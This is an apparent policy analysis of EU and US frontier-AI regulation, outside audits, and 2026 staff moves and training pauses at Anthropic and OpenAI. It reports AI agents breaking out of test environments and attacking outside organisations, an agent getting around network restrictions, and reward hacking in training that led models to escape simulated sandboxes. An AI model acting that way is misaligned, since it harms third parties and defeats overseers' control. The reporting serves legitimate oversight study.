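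The regulator therefore competes with developers and independent evaluators for the same scarce experts, so hiring another 120 from those groups could reduce safety research elsewhere.

The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but none in AI safety. According to tportal, he told an audience in London early in the year that the Commission could make companies use state-of-the-art methods for evaluating models. The Code's provision on these methods is the part most likely to lead to research. The unit's success will depend on whether its staff can recognise an outdated method even when a developer describes it well.

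### What the Commission has asked

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

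Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers keep people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor the use of their models after release. She would not name the developers it wrote to, but said it had not written to every developer of advanced models because it had been in close contact with some for months. In a separate set of requests, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with the copyright rules. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

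These accounts do not list research spending among the topics of the requests. The questions about outside evaluators come closest, because a full answer would have to name the evaluators and describe the access they had. A developer can answer most of the others by describing its procedures. Lawyers, security managers and policy staff do that work, so the direct effect of the requests was more compliance work. The requests could still affect research later if the office finds an answer inadequate and tells the developer to improve its methods.

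In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar intrusions into three organisations. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the Commission was demanding answers from both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of Euronews' reporting, the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

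On Friday 6 November 2026 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the number of incidents and which of them took place in Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that developers themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

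According to a Rapporteur report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the developers had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response to the incidents, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

A complete answer about changed practices would be the first official description of a developer's safety work before and after a particular date, but it would not isolate the effect of the law. A developer that tightened its test environments in August 2026 might have feared a fine, another break-in, a lawsuit or the loss of customers, and would have done the same work in each case. The question about monitoring is more likely to lead to research, because developers can buy better isolation for a test environment but would need to find new ways to watch a model's reasoning if their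 existing methods stopped working.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research activities, and the agents escaped during tests, before the models were on the market in that form. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the Act applies matters more for research budgets than the size of any fine, because developers do most of their work on models before release, and containing agents at that stage takes engineers and computing power. If the Act does not apply, developers will decide for themselves how much of each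 to provide.

The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after enforcement began, neither company had faced formal proceedings or a fine. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, had already noted criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

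### Money and staff

The company documents, Commission statements and press reports described above don't include what any developer spent to comply with the Act, or mention any team created for that purpose or any evaluator hired because of the Code. This is only weak evidence that developers made no such hires, since companies seldom announce them and journalists seldom report them. Showing that the Act produced no new jobs would require a systematic search of job advertisements, appointments in Brussels, employees' public statements and evaluators' client lists.

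Job advertisements are probably the most useful of these, because companies publish them for their own reasons and many remain in web archives. A researcher could sort them by the work described, counting the preparation of Model Reports as compliance and the invention of tests for manipulation as safety research. It would be hard to tell how many of the posts would have existed without the rules, because the companies were growing several-fold.

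One way to estimate the Code's effect on research hiring is to compare a topic that the Code newly requires with one that it does not. In an invented example, a developer advertised 10 research posts on manipulation in the year before the Code and 24 in the year after. Over the same period, its posts in interpretability, which the Code does not require, rose from 20 to 30. Manipulation posts might also have grown by half without the Code, to 15, so the estimated effect is 9 additional posts.

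This estimate is too high if the mandated work crowded out other safety research, as sceptics worry it does. If the developer had planned to advertise 35 interpretability posts but cancelled five to pay for work on manipulation, the proper comparison would be growth of 75 per cent. Manipulation posts would then have risen to about 17 or 18 without the law, so the law's effect would be 6 or 7 posts. Comparing the developer with Meta, which is outside the Code, would not help much either, because the Act binds Meta too.

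The AI Office could do better with records that only it can demand. The answers about outside evaluators should show how many each developer used and on what terms, and the office could publish totals without naming companies. In an open letter to the European Council, summarised in Uuk's November newsletter, The Future Society and other safety organisations point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. An inspector who could check how much computing power a developer used might also be able to see how much went to safety experiments, although the letter does not propose this.

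Two other channels could provide evidence about staff. The Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower tool. A safety researcher whose manager had moved a whole team to writing reports could use it, though the move would breach the Code only if it left the people responsible for risk without adequate resources. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside developers' offices (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). These teams would see who does the work each day more clearly than any written report could show.

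### Paperwork, new subjects and early days

One argument that the Act has mainly produced paperwork is that OpenAI itself describes its main EU document as an explanation of existing practice. The Commission has so far requested more descriptions. Martino Lena adds that developers still partly define what compliance and frontier safety mean, and that the law does not make them disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would reveal them without dictating them. Developers that set their own standards can usually meet them without new research.

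OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack less than two months after it published its framework. The attack is better evidence about the quality of OpenAI's safeguards than about its budget, because a company can spend more on safety and still fail to contain its agents. Even a framework that manages risk well on average will not prevent every incident, so critics would be too quick to take the attack as further proof that the document changed nothing.

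The best evidence for a real shift is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both added manipulation, a risk the Code names, to their public frameworks. DeepMind's threshold also implies testing. This supports the expectation that the Code would change the subjects of safety work more than its volume. It doesn't show that either company spent more on safety in total, because the staff working on manipulation could have come from other safety projects.

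Enforcement might now change which risks developers research. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warned in Dagens PS against devoting all the Commission's enforcement resources to cybersecurity and loss of control because of the headlines. If most of the Commission's questions concern escaped agents, a developer has good reason to move people to that problem and do the minimum on manipulation. That might be the right priority after the events of 2026, but the Commission's questions would then shape research more than the text of the law did.

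According to Lawfare's analysis, the AI Office's choices in its first months will determine whether developers take the Code seriously, which is a reason to wait before drawing conclusions. Enforcement is too recent to have had much effect on research. Developers plan computing power a year or more ahead, and an investigation that begins in early 2027 could take a long time to reach a decision.

But the law should have started to affect research before enforcement began. Carmakers, for example, did much of their emissions research before the limits took effect. AI developers had known since mid-2024 that the duties would apply from August 2025, so if the Act was going to prompt research in advance, some of it should already have happened. There is little evidence from that period because nobody outside the companies recorded who was working on what, and waiting will not produce more. If the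 Commission investigated OpenAI or Anthropic, it could ask for staffing and computing records from 2024 onward, as long as the companies have kept them.

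## US state laws on frontier AI, and the market for outside audits

The United States has no federal law like the EU AI Act, but three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Governors signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. All three require much less testing than the EU's Code of Practice. Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer keeps its promises.

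### The three laws

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model would have to help someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, which the EU Code covers.

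The table is based on the texts of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also uses two law firms' summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

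| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
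| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

It is unclear how many companies these thresholds cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The think tank CSIS counted only xAI and OpenAI, because Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026 showed three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS's count is probably too low, since developers seldom publish their training compute. It leaves out Anthropic, even though Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53.

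### Disclosure and process duties

Most of the rules require disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside testers and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). When it releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can put this summary in the system card, the technical report that developers already publish with a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by reporting that.

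Each developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. EU law is less clear about models that a company never releases. But the states don't specify how a developer should carry out its risk assessments.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under that wording, OpenAI might not have had to tell California about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although the European Commission soon demanded answers about it.

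The main process requirement is that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" the framework it publishes, so it has to follow the procedures it describes. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The state does not set the framework's content. New York comes closest to doing so, because its law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject and lets the new office write further rules on reporting.

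None of the three laws requires interpretability research or sets a minimum level of robustness. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* gives SB 53 zero out of three for explainability and notes that the law doesn't mandate red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The analysis is a brief scoring exercise based on its own list of principles, but the text of SB 53 supports both points.

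The fines are small. The attorney general can seek $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026. A developer publicly found to have lied about safety could also lose customers. But if keeping a promise would delay a major release by even a day, the fine alone gives a developer little reason to keep it.

### Why the lighter bills passed

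CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compares six state bills with the EU Code, the commitments developers made at the Seoul summit and a proposal by Anthropic. It finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble industry practice became law.

The clearest failure is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also included annual outside audits and fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, ten times the limit in SB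 53.

One veto is weak evidence for a general rule. Changes to the other bills are stronger evidence, because legislators in both California and New York removed a requirement for outside audits. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. New York's first version of the RAISE Act required outside audits, barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators have since removed all of these provisions.

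Sources disagree about when New York dropped the audit requirement. CSIS writes that the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 no longer contained it, while the law firm Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the signed version still did. Hochul signed on the understanding that the legislature would amend the law. She objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law of March 2026 has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms.

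Illinois kept its audit requirement, so industry opposition does not always succeed. The Illinois version may have been easier to accept because the auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and the first audit is not due until 2028.

The legislators expected SB 53 to require little new work from the leading companies. The bill's findings state that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, and cite inconsistent reporting as a reason to make them mandatory. Brookings also says the law largely codifies what major companies already claim to do. The additional spending should therefore be greatest at a company that had no framework, and close to the cost of a few lawyers at the others.

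This makes the state laws a poor test of mandates in general. If a bill tends to pass only when developers already do most of what it requires, existing laws will show small effects even if a stricter one would have shifted a lot of money. This selection probably didn't affect the 1970 car emission limits, which Congress passed although no carmaker could meet them.

### Anthropic's two documents

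In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It also explains how the company sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the framework reflects practices it has followed for years.

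Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, which it has used to decide what to develop and release. It kept that policy as a separate, voluntary account of what it considers best practice, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legally required framework.

California can fine a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. By designating one document as its framework for legal purposes, Anthropic has probably limited that risk to the promises in that document. The protection may be incomplete, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and a prosecutor could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits this definition. The law's ban on materially false statements about managing such risks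 also applies wherever a developer makes them.

Keeping a voluntary policy could help research, because safety researchers often discover that a test does not measure what they thought it did. Under a voluntary policy, they can try an experimental test and later abandon it without asking whether the company has broken the law. A developer that put all its safety commitments into its legal framework would have a reason to promise only tests it was sure it could repeat.

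The drawback is that legal pressure protects only part of the work. Suppose a developer's voluntary policy commits it to eight kinds of test, but its legal framework commits it to only four of them. If computing power runs short before a release, managers will probably cut the other four first. Those tests may be the newer ones, from which researchers would have learned the most. The developer could then spend less on safety while complying fully with the law.

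### Whether anyone checks

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group adds that the law lets a company publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. The law also doesn't require developers to reduce a catastrophic risk they find in a model already in use. The law firm Akerman likewise sees no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking that a developer follows its own framework.

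Anthropic replies that the law keeps developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensifies. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish and justify the change, which gives employees, journalists and customers a chance to object. Americans for Responsible Innovation grants that SB 53 holds companies legally accountable to their own commitments.

Both sides are partly right, because the effect depends on whether a developer has already made specific promises. If it has, legal force makes them riskier to break and may protect a safety team's budget in a bad year. Otherwise, the law gives it a reason to stay vague. A developer can be fined for breaking a promise to spend four weeks testing every model for help with biological weapons, but almost certainly not for breaking a promise to test "as appropriate". Whistleblowers can likewise report a broken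 promise only if it was specific enough to show that the developer broke it.

### The Illinois audit

SB 315 is meant to fill the gap in verification. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework section. The auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require, and doesn't have to test a model. News reports have described the audits more broadly than the law requires. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, for example, says that the law enables "independent inspections of AI systems".

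The auditor can see unredacted documents and whatever else it reasonably needs. It must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority over safety. It must also explain its methods and name the people who worked on the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

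This kind of audit gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises 200 tests per model in its framework and runs 150, while another promises "appropriate testing" and runs 20. The first may receive a report listing material deviations and the second a clean one, although the first ran more than seven times as many tests. Published reports could still embarrass the second developer if auditors described its testing in detail, but auditors don't have to judge whether a framework is good enough.

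Nobody knows yet what the audits will cost. One that took ten people three months would cost $1.25 million, at $500,000 a year for each auditor. That is about 0.02 per cent of what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 on computing not used to serve customers. It is also more than the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money might do better to skip the first audit. If the estimate is roughly right, the $3 million maximum for later violations removes that incentive.

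### Voluntary verification in California and Washington

California returned to outside checks in 2026 with two laws. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, under the state's Government Operations Agency, in which independent verification organisations will assess AI systems and models. The office of Jerry McNerney, the state senator behind it, says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets requirements for the organisations' expertise. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

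The two laws concern the quality of auditors but do not require developers to hire any. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors", able to assess whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum, which is a more ambitious task than the Illinois audit. To certify more than compliance, an organisation needs its own safety standard and tests to measure models against it, and developing those could be research.

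The scheme depends on developers wanting the certificate. Business customers, insurers or courts might value it, but developers with good safeguards would have more reason to apply than those with poor ones, so the companies whose safety work most needs checking could stay out. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, and AI safety groups supported the bill. Technology trade associations opposed it even though certification would be voluntary. The associations may have expected it to become compulsory later.

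The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that never appoints an auditor would break its promise but face no legal penalty. Still, the accord may lead developers to hire auditors before Illinois requires it, and they may want one firm to do the audits for both.

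Congress could also change the demand for audits. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, provides for independent verification organisations but would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits. Until Congress decides, a developer has reason to delay building a permanent team around any one state's rules.

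### Who could do the audits

The Illinois law creates a small market for audits. If it covers eight developers and each audit takes the 2.5 years of work assumed above, the industry needs 20 full-time auditors, at a cost of about $10 million a year. If CSIS is right that only two companies qualify, the industry needs five. The difficulty will be finding people who understand frontier models well enough to know when a developer's records are incomplete.

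Existing evaluators have that knowledge. METR, the non-profit that wrote the free template for safety frameworks, tests what models can do without human help, and Apollo Research studies whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Their main skill is testing models, but an Illinois auditor will mostly read records and interview staff. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which research organisations may never have used.

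Accounting firms know those standards and already assess companies' internal controls. They would need technical help, but under SB 315 an auditor can qualify through experience contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could lead the audit and hire a few specialists. New firms could offer both auditing and technical skills from the start, and California's registry might help developers find them.

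CSIS worries that placing duties on evaluators, as Illinois does, could discourage independent researchers from entering the field. A small group might not want to sign a formal opinion on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk seems moderate in Illinois, because the law fines developers and researchers who only want to test models do not have to become auditors.

SB 315 bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and from linking the fee to the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't stop it from switching auditors after an unfavourable report. That matters because auditors have so few customers. If three firms share six developers equally, each developer provides half of a firm's income from these audits. The EU Code's ban on financial dependence raises the same difficulty. Contract laboratories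 that tested pesticides also depended on repeat business from the companies whose products they judged.

Illinois could have reduced this problem cheaply. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could have chosen the auditors itself and paid them from the same fees. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models and may fear losing access if it publishes something damaging.

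### Research added or replaced

Whether outside work adds to safety research depends on the kind of work and on how the developer's own team responds. A compliance audit is unlikely to add much. It produces a judgement about one company's records, and the developer can restrict note-taking and copying to protect its secrets, so an auditor can take few lessons about safety methods from one client to the next. An audit also cannot easily replace in-house research, because it does not test models. It hinders research mainly by taking up safety staff's time with finding documents and answering questions.

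Outside testing of models has more potential to either add to or displace a developer's own research. Suppose a developer's staff spend 100 days testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks, and an outside evaluator spends 20 days on the same question. If the outsiders try attacks that the staff had not considered, the developer gains 20 days of new work. If they repeat the staff's tests, the result is more trustworthy but no one learns a new method. If managers then cut the in-house work to 80 days because outsiders are covering the rest, the total is still 100 days and the developer's team has lost experience.

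The state laws would not reveal which of these had happened. A transparency report must include the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but not how much testing the developer's own staff did. Regulators would need to know both for several successive models to see whether one fell as the other rose.

Outside audits seem unlikely to replace in-house testing completely, since few chemical companies outsourced all of their REACH compliance work. Frontier developers also have a commercial reason to test in-house, because they need results during training, long before they would show a model to outsiders.

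An accounting firm that checks records could rely mainly on accountants and lawyers, so the Illinois audit may take few people away from safety research. Verification organisations that design their own tests would need many more researchers. The Illinois reports must name the people who worked on each audit, and if those names are not redacted, outsiders could count how many had worked on a developer's safety team.

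## Research staff and computing power moved without a legal mandate

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, and Anthropic moved well over a hundred people to security and safety work. No law required either company to do this. Any estimate of a mandate's effect has to exclude shifts like these, which happen for other reasons.

### Anthropic's staff moves

After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions in July 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented moving 150 product engineers to security work as one of Anthropic's responses.

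The transfer had begun in early April, more than three months before the disclosures, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its new Mythos model was worth stealing and autonomous agents were doing more of its internal work. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved out of pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, and reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

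If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, at the $2 million a year each assumed earlier for evaluation staff, the move cost about $75 million. That is more than three times the rough estimate of $22 million a year for staffing the evaluations in the EU's Code of Practice. But little of the work was safety research. Engineers removed accounts with standing access to model weights, set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic and retired old infrastructure.

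Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a second round on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps towards voluntarily following the AI legislation he proposes. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. A total of about 150 would be roughly 3 per cent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September.

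The second round is closer to what advocates of mandates want, because the dozens of staff who moved first in that round came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. They may take some of their chip allocation with them, but Anthropic has published no figures on that.

### Which changes lasted

A pause, a staff move and a new research project affect safety research differently. A pause delays work on capabilities, but it adds to safety research only if people use the time for it. Anthropic has more customer demand than its chips can meet, so when a training run is delayed, it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

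| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers and some researchers to security and related work | Staff move | Over for most teams by early summer |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month | Pause | Over, but it led to a stricter review of tasks |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Pause | Evaluations and most of the training resumed by 31 August |
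| August | OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning and held back its largest planned run | Pause | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| August onwards | Anthropic studied how cheating in training affects behaviour, and added new tests | New research | Tests now part of its pre-release checks |
| September | OpenAI stopped its most capable models from using tools in most training and testing | Pause | No restart date announced in September |
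| September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release decision | Apparently still unreleased |
| Autumn | Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model | Pause | In force until at least January |
| Autumn | Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff, then began moving over 100 more | Staff move | Under way |

The August pauses lasted weeks. Anthropic used the time to build a classifier that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic kept using the classifier when testing resumed.

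The clearest example of new safety research came from Anthropic's suspicion that flawed training tasks had taught its models bad habits. Some tasks let a model collect the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. Researchers trained a model on 80 real tasks with such flaws, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. It tended to break out of the simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

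This experiment probably cost far less than the staff moves, but its result could help any developer that uses reinforcement learning. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour behind the incidents, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

OpenAI's changes are harder to follow. It described its August pauses in a September 2026 post, *Path to Astra*. After another agent got around its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused more widely and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported that month. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of concerns among its researchers. The article's timeline, published after Amodei's 30 November essay, shows no later release. None of these reports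 says how many people OpenAI moved to safety work, if any.

Anthropic's delay was the main pause known to be in force at the start of December. The company postponed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Amodei said the delay was mainly for better protection of the model's weights and better alignment, and denied that any incident had prompted it. He promised to extend it if progress was not satisfactory. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that smaller research projects continued and that the company had also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

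Outsiders cannot check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before the essay, telling investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had put off pretraining for more than a month to guard against theft. The blogger nevertheless believes that the company did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a law written to protect investors made a voluntary safety measure more credible.

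Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help make future models more capable. The rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, so researchers who want the new model sooner have a reason to describe their project as safety work. Anthropic itself decides whether that description is accurate.

### Two pledges

In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety. It announced a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

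In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI told US senators that summer that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not one team.

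That interpretation makes the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI could count its monitoring classifiers, for example. No outsider audited the total, so nobody can say whether OpenAI kept the promise under its own interpretation.

OpenAI's promise was based on the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if kept in full, it could have come to a small share of the company's resources. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units a year at that point and gave safety 5 a year for four years. If its supply tripled every year after the first, the safety team's share would fall from 5 per cent to 1.7, then 0.6, then 0.2.

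Anthropic's main pledge, in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The pledge did not concern spending. Anthropic weakened the policy in steps, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's history. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an independent group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. SaferAI cut it again, to 1.7, a year later.

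On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on regular risk reports and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but nonbinding. In June it offered to slow down if rivals verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* is sceptical of that condition.

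Anthropic then delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said the company's alignment and security were below the standard it wanted for the next generation, which is close to the situation in which its old policy would have required a pause. Written pledges therefore predicted behaviour poorly at both companies. OpenAI's team reportedly did not get the computing power it had been promised, and Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its promise to do so. Because it dropped the promise, Anthropic can now end its pause whenever it likes without breaking its own policy.

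In the best-known pledges of autumn 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but finds that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Neither the evaluator pledges nor the 14-day rule reserves a share of money or computing power for safety, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge did.

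### Customers, courts and investors

Some safety work also improves the product. During the freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of its reinforcement learning tasks for problems such as reward hacking, broken instructions and misconfiguration. A model that learns to pass tests without solving the problem is also worse at writing code for customers, so the company had a commercial reason to repair the tasks.

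Customers also press for weaker restrictions. In early September, Anthropic said that its safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic could have achieved this by making its classifier more accurate, which takes research, or by changing the threshold so that it blocked fewer requests, which takes almost none.

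Amodei argues that customers and job candidates push developers towards safety. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This could move resources, since skilled researchers are scarce. But Amodei benefits if people believe his claim, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers want.

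Lawsuits can cost much more than regulators' fines. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books was about eleven times the largest fine the EU could impose on it under the AI Act in 2026. But that suit concerned copyright. A court can award damages for a safety failure only after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to the developer. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep liability alongside new regulation and thinks neither is enough alone.

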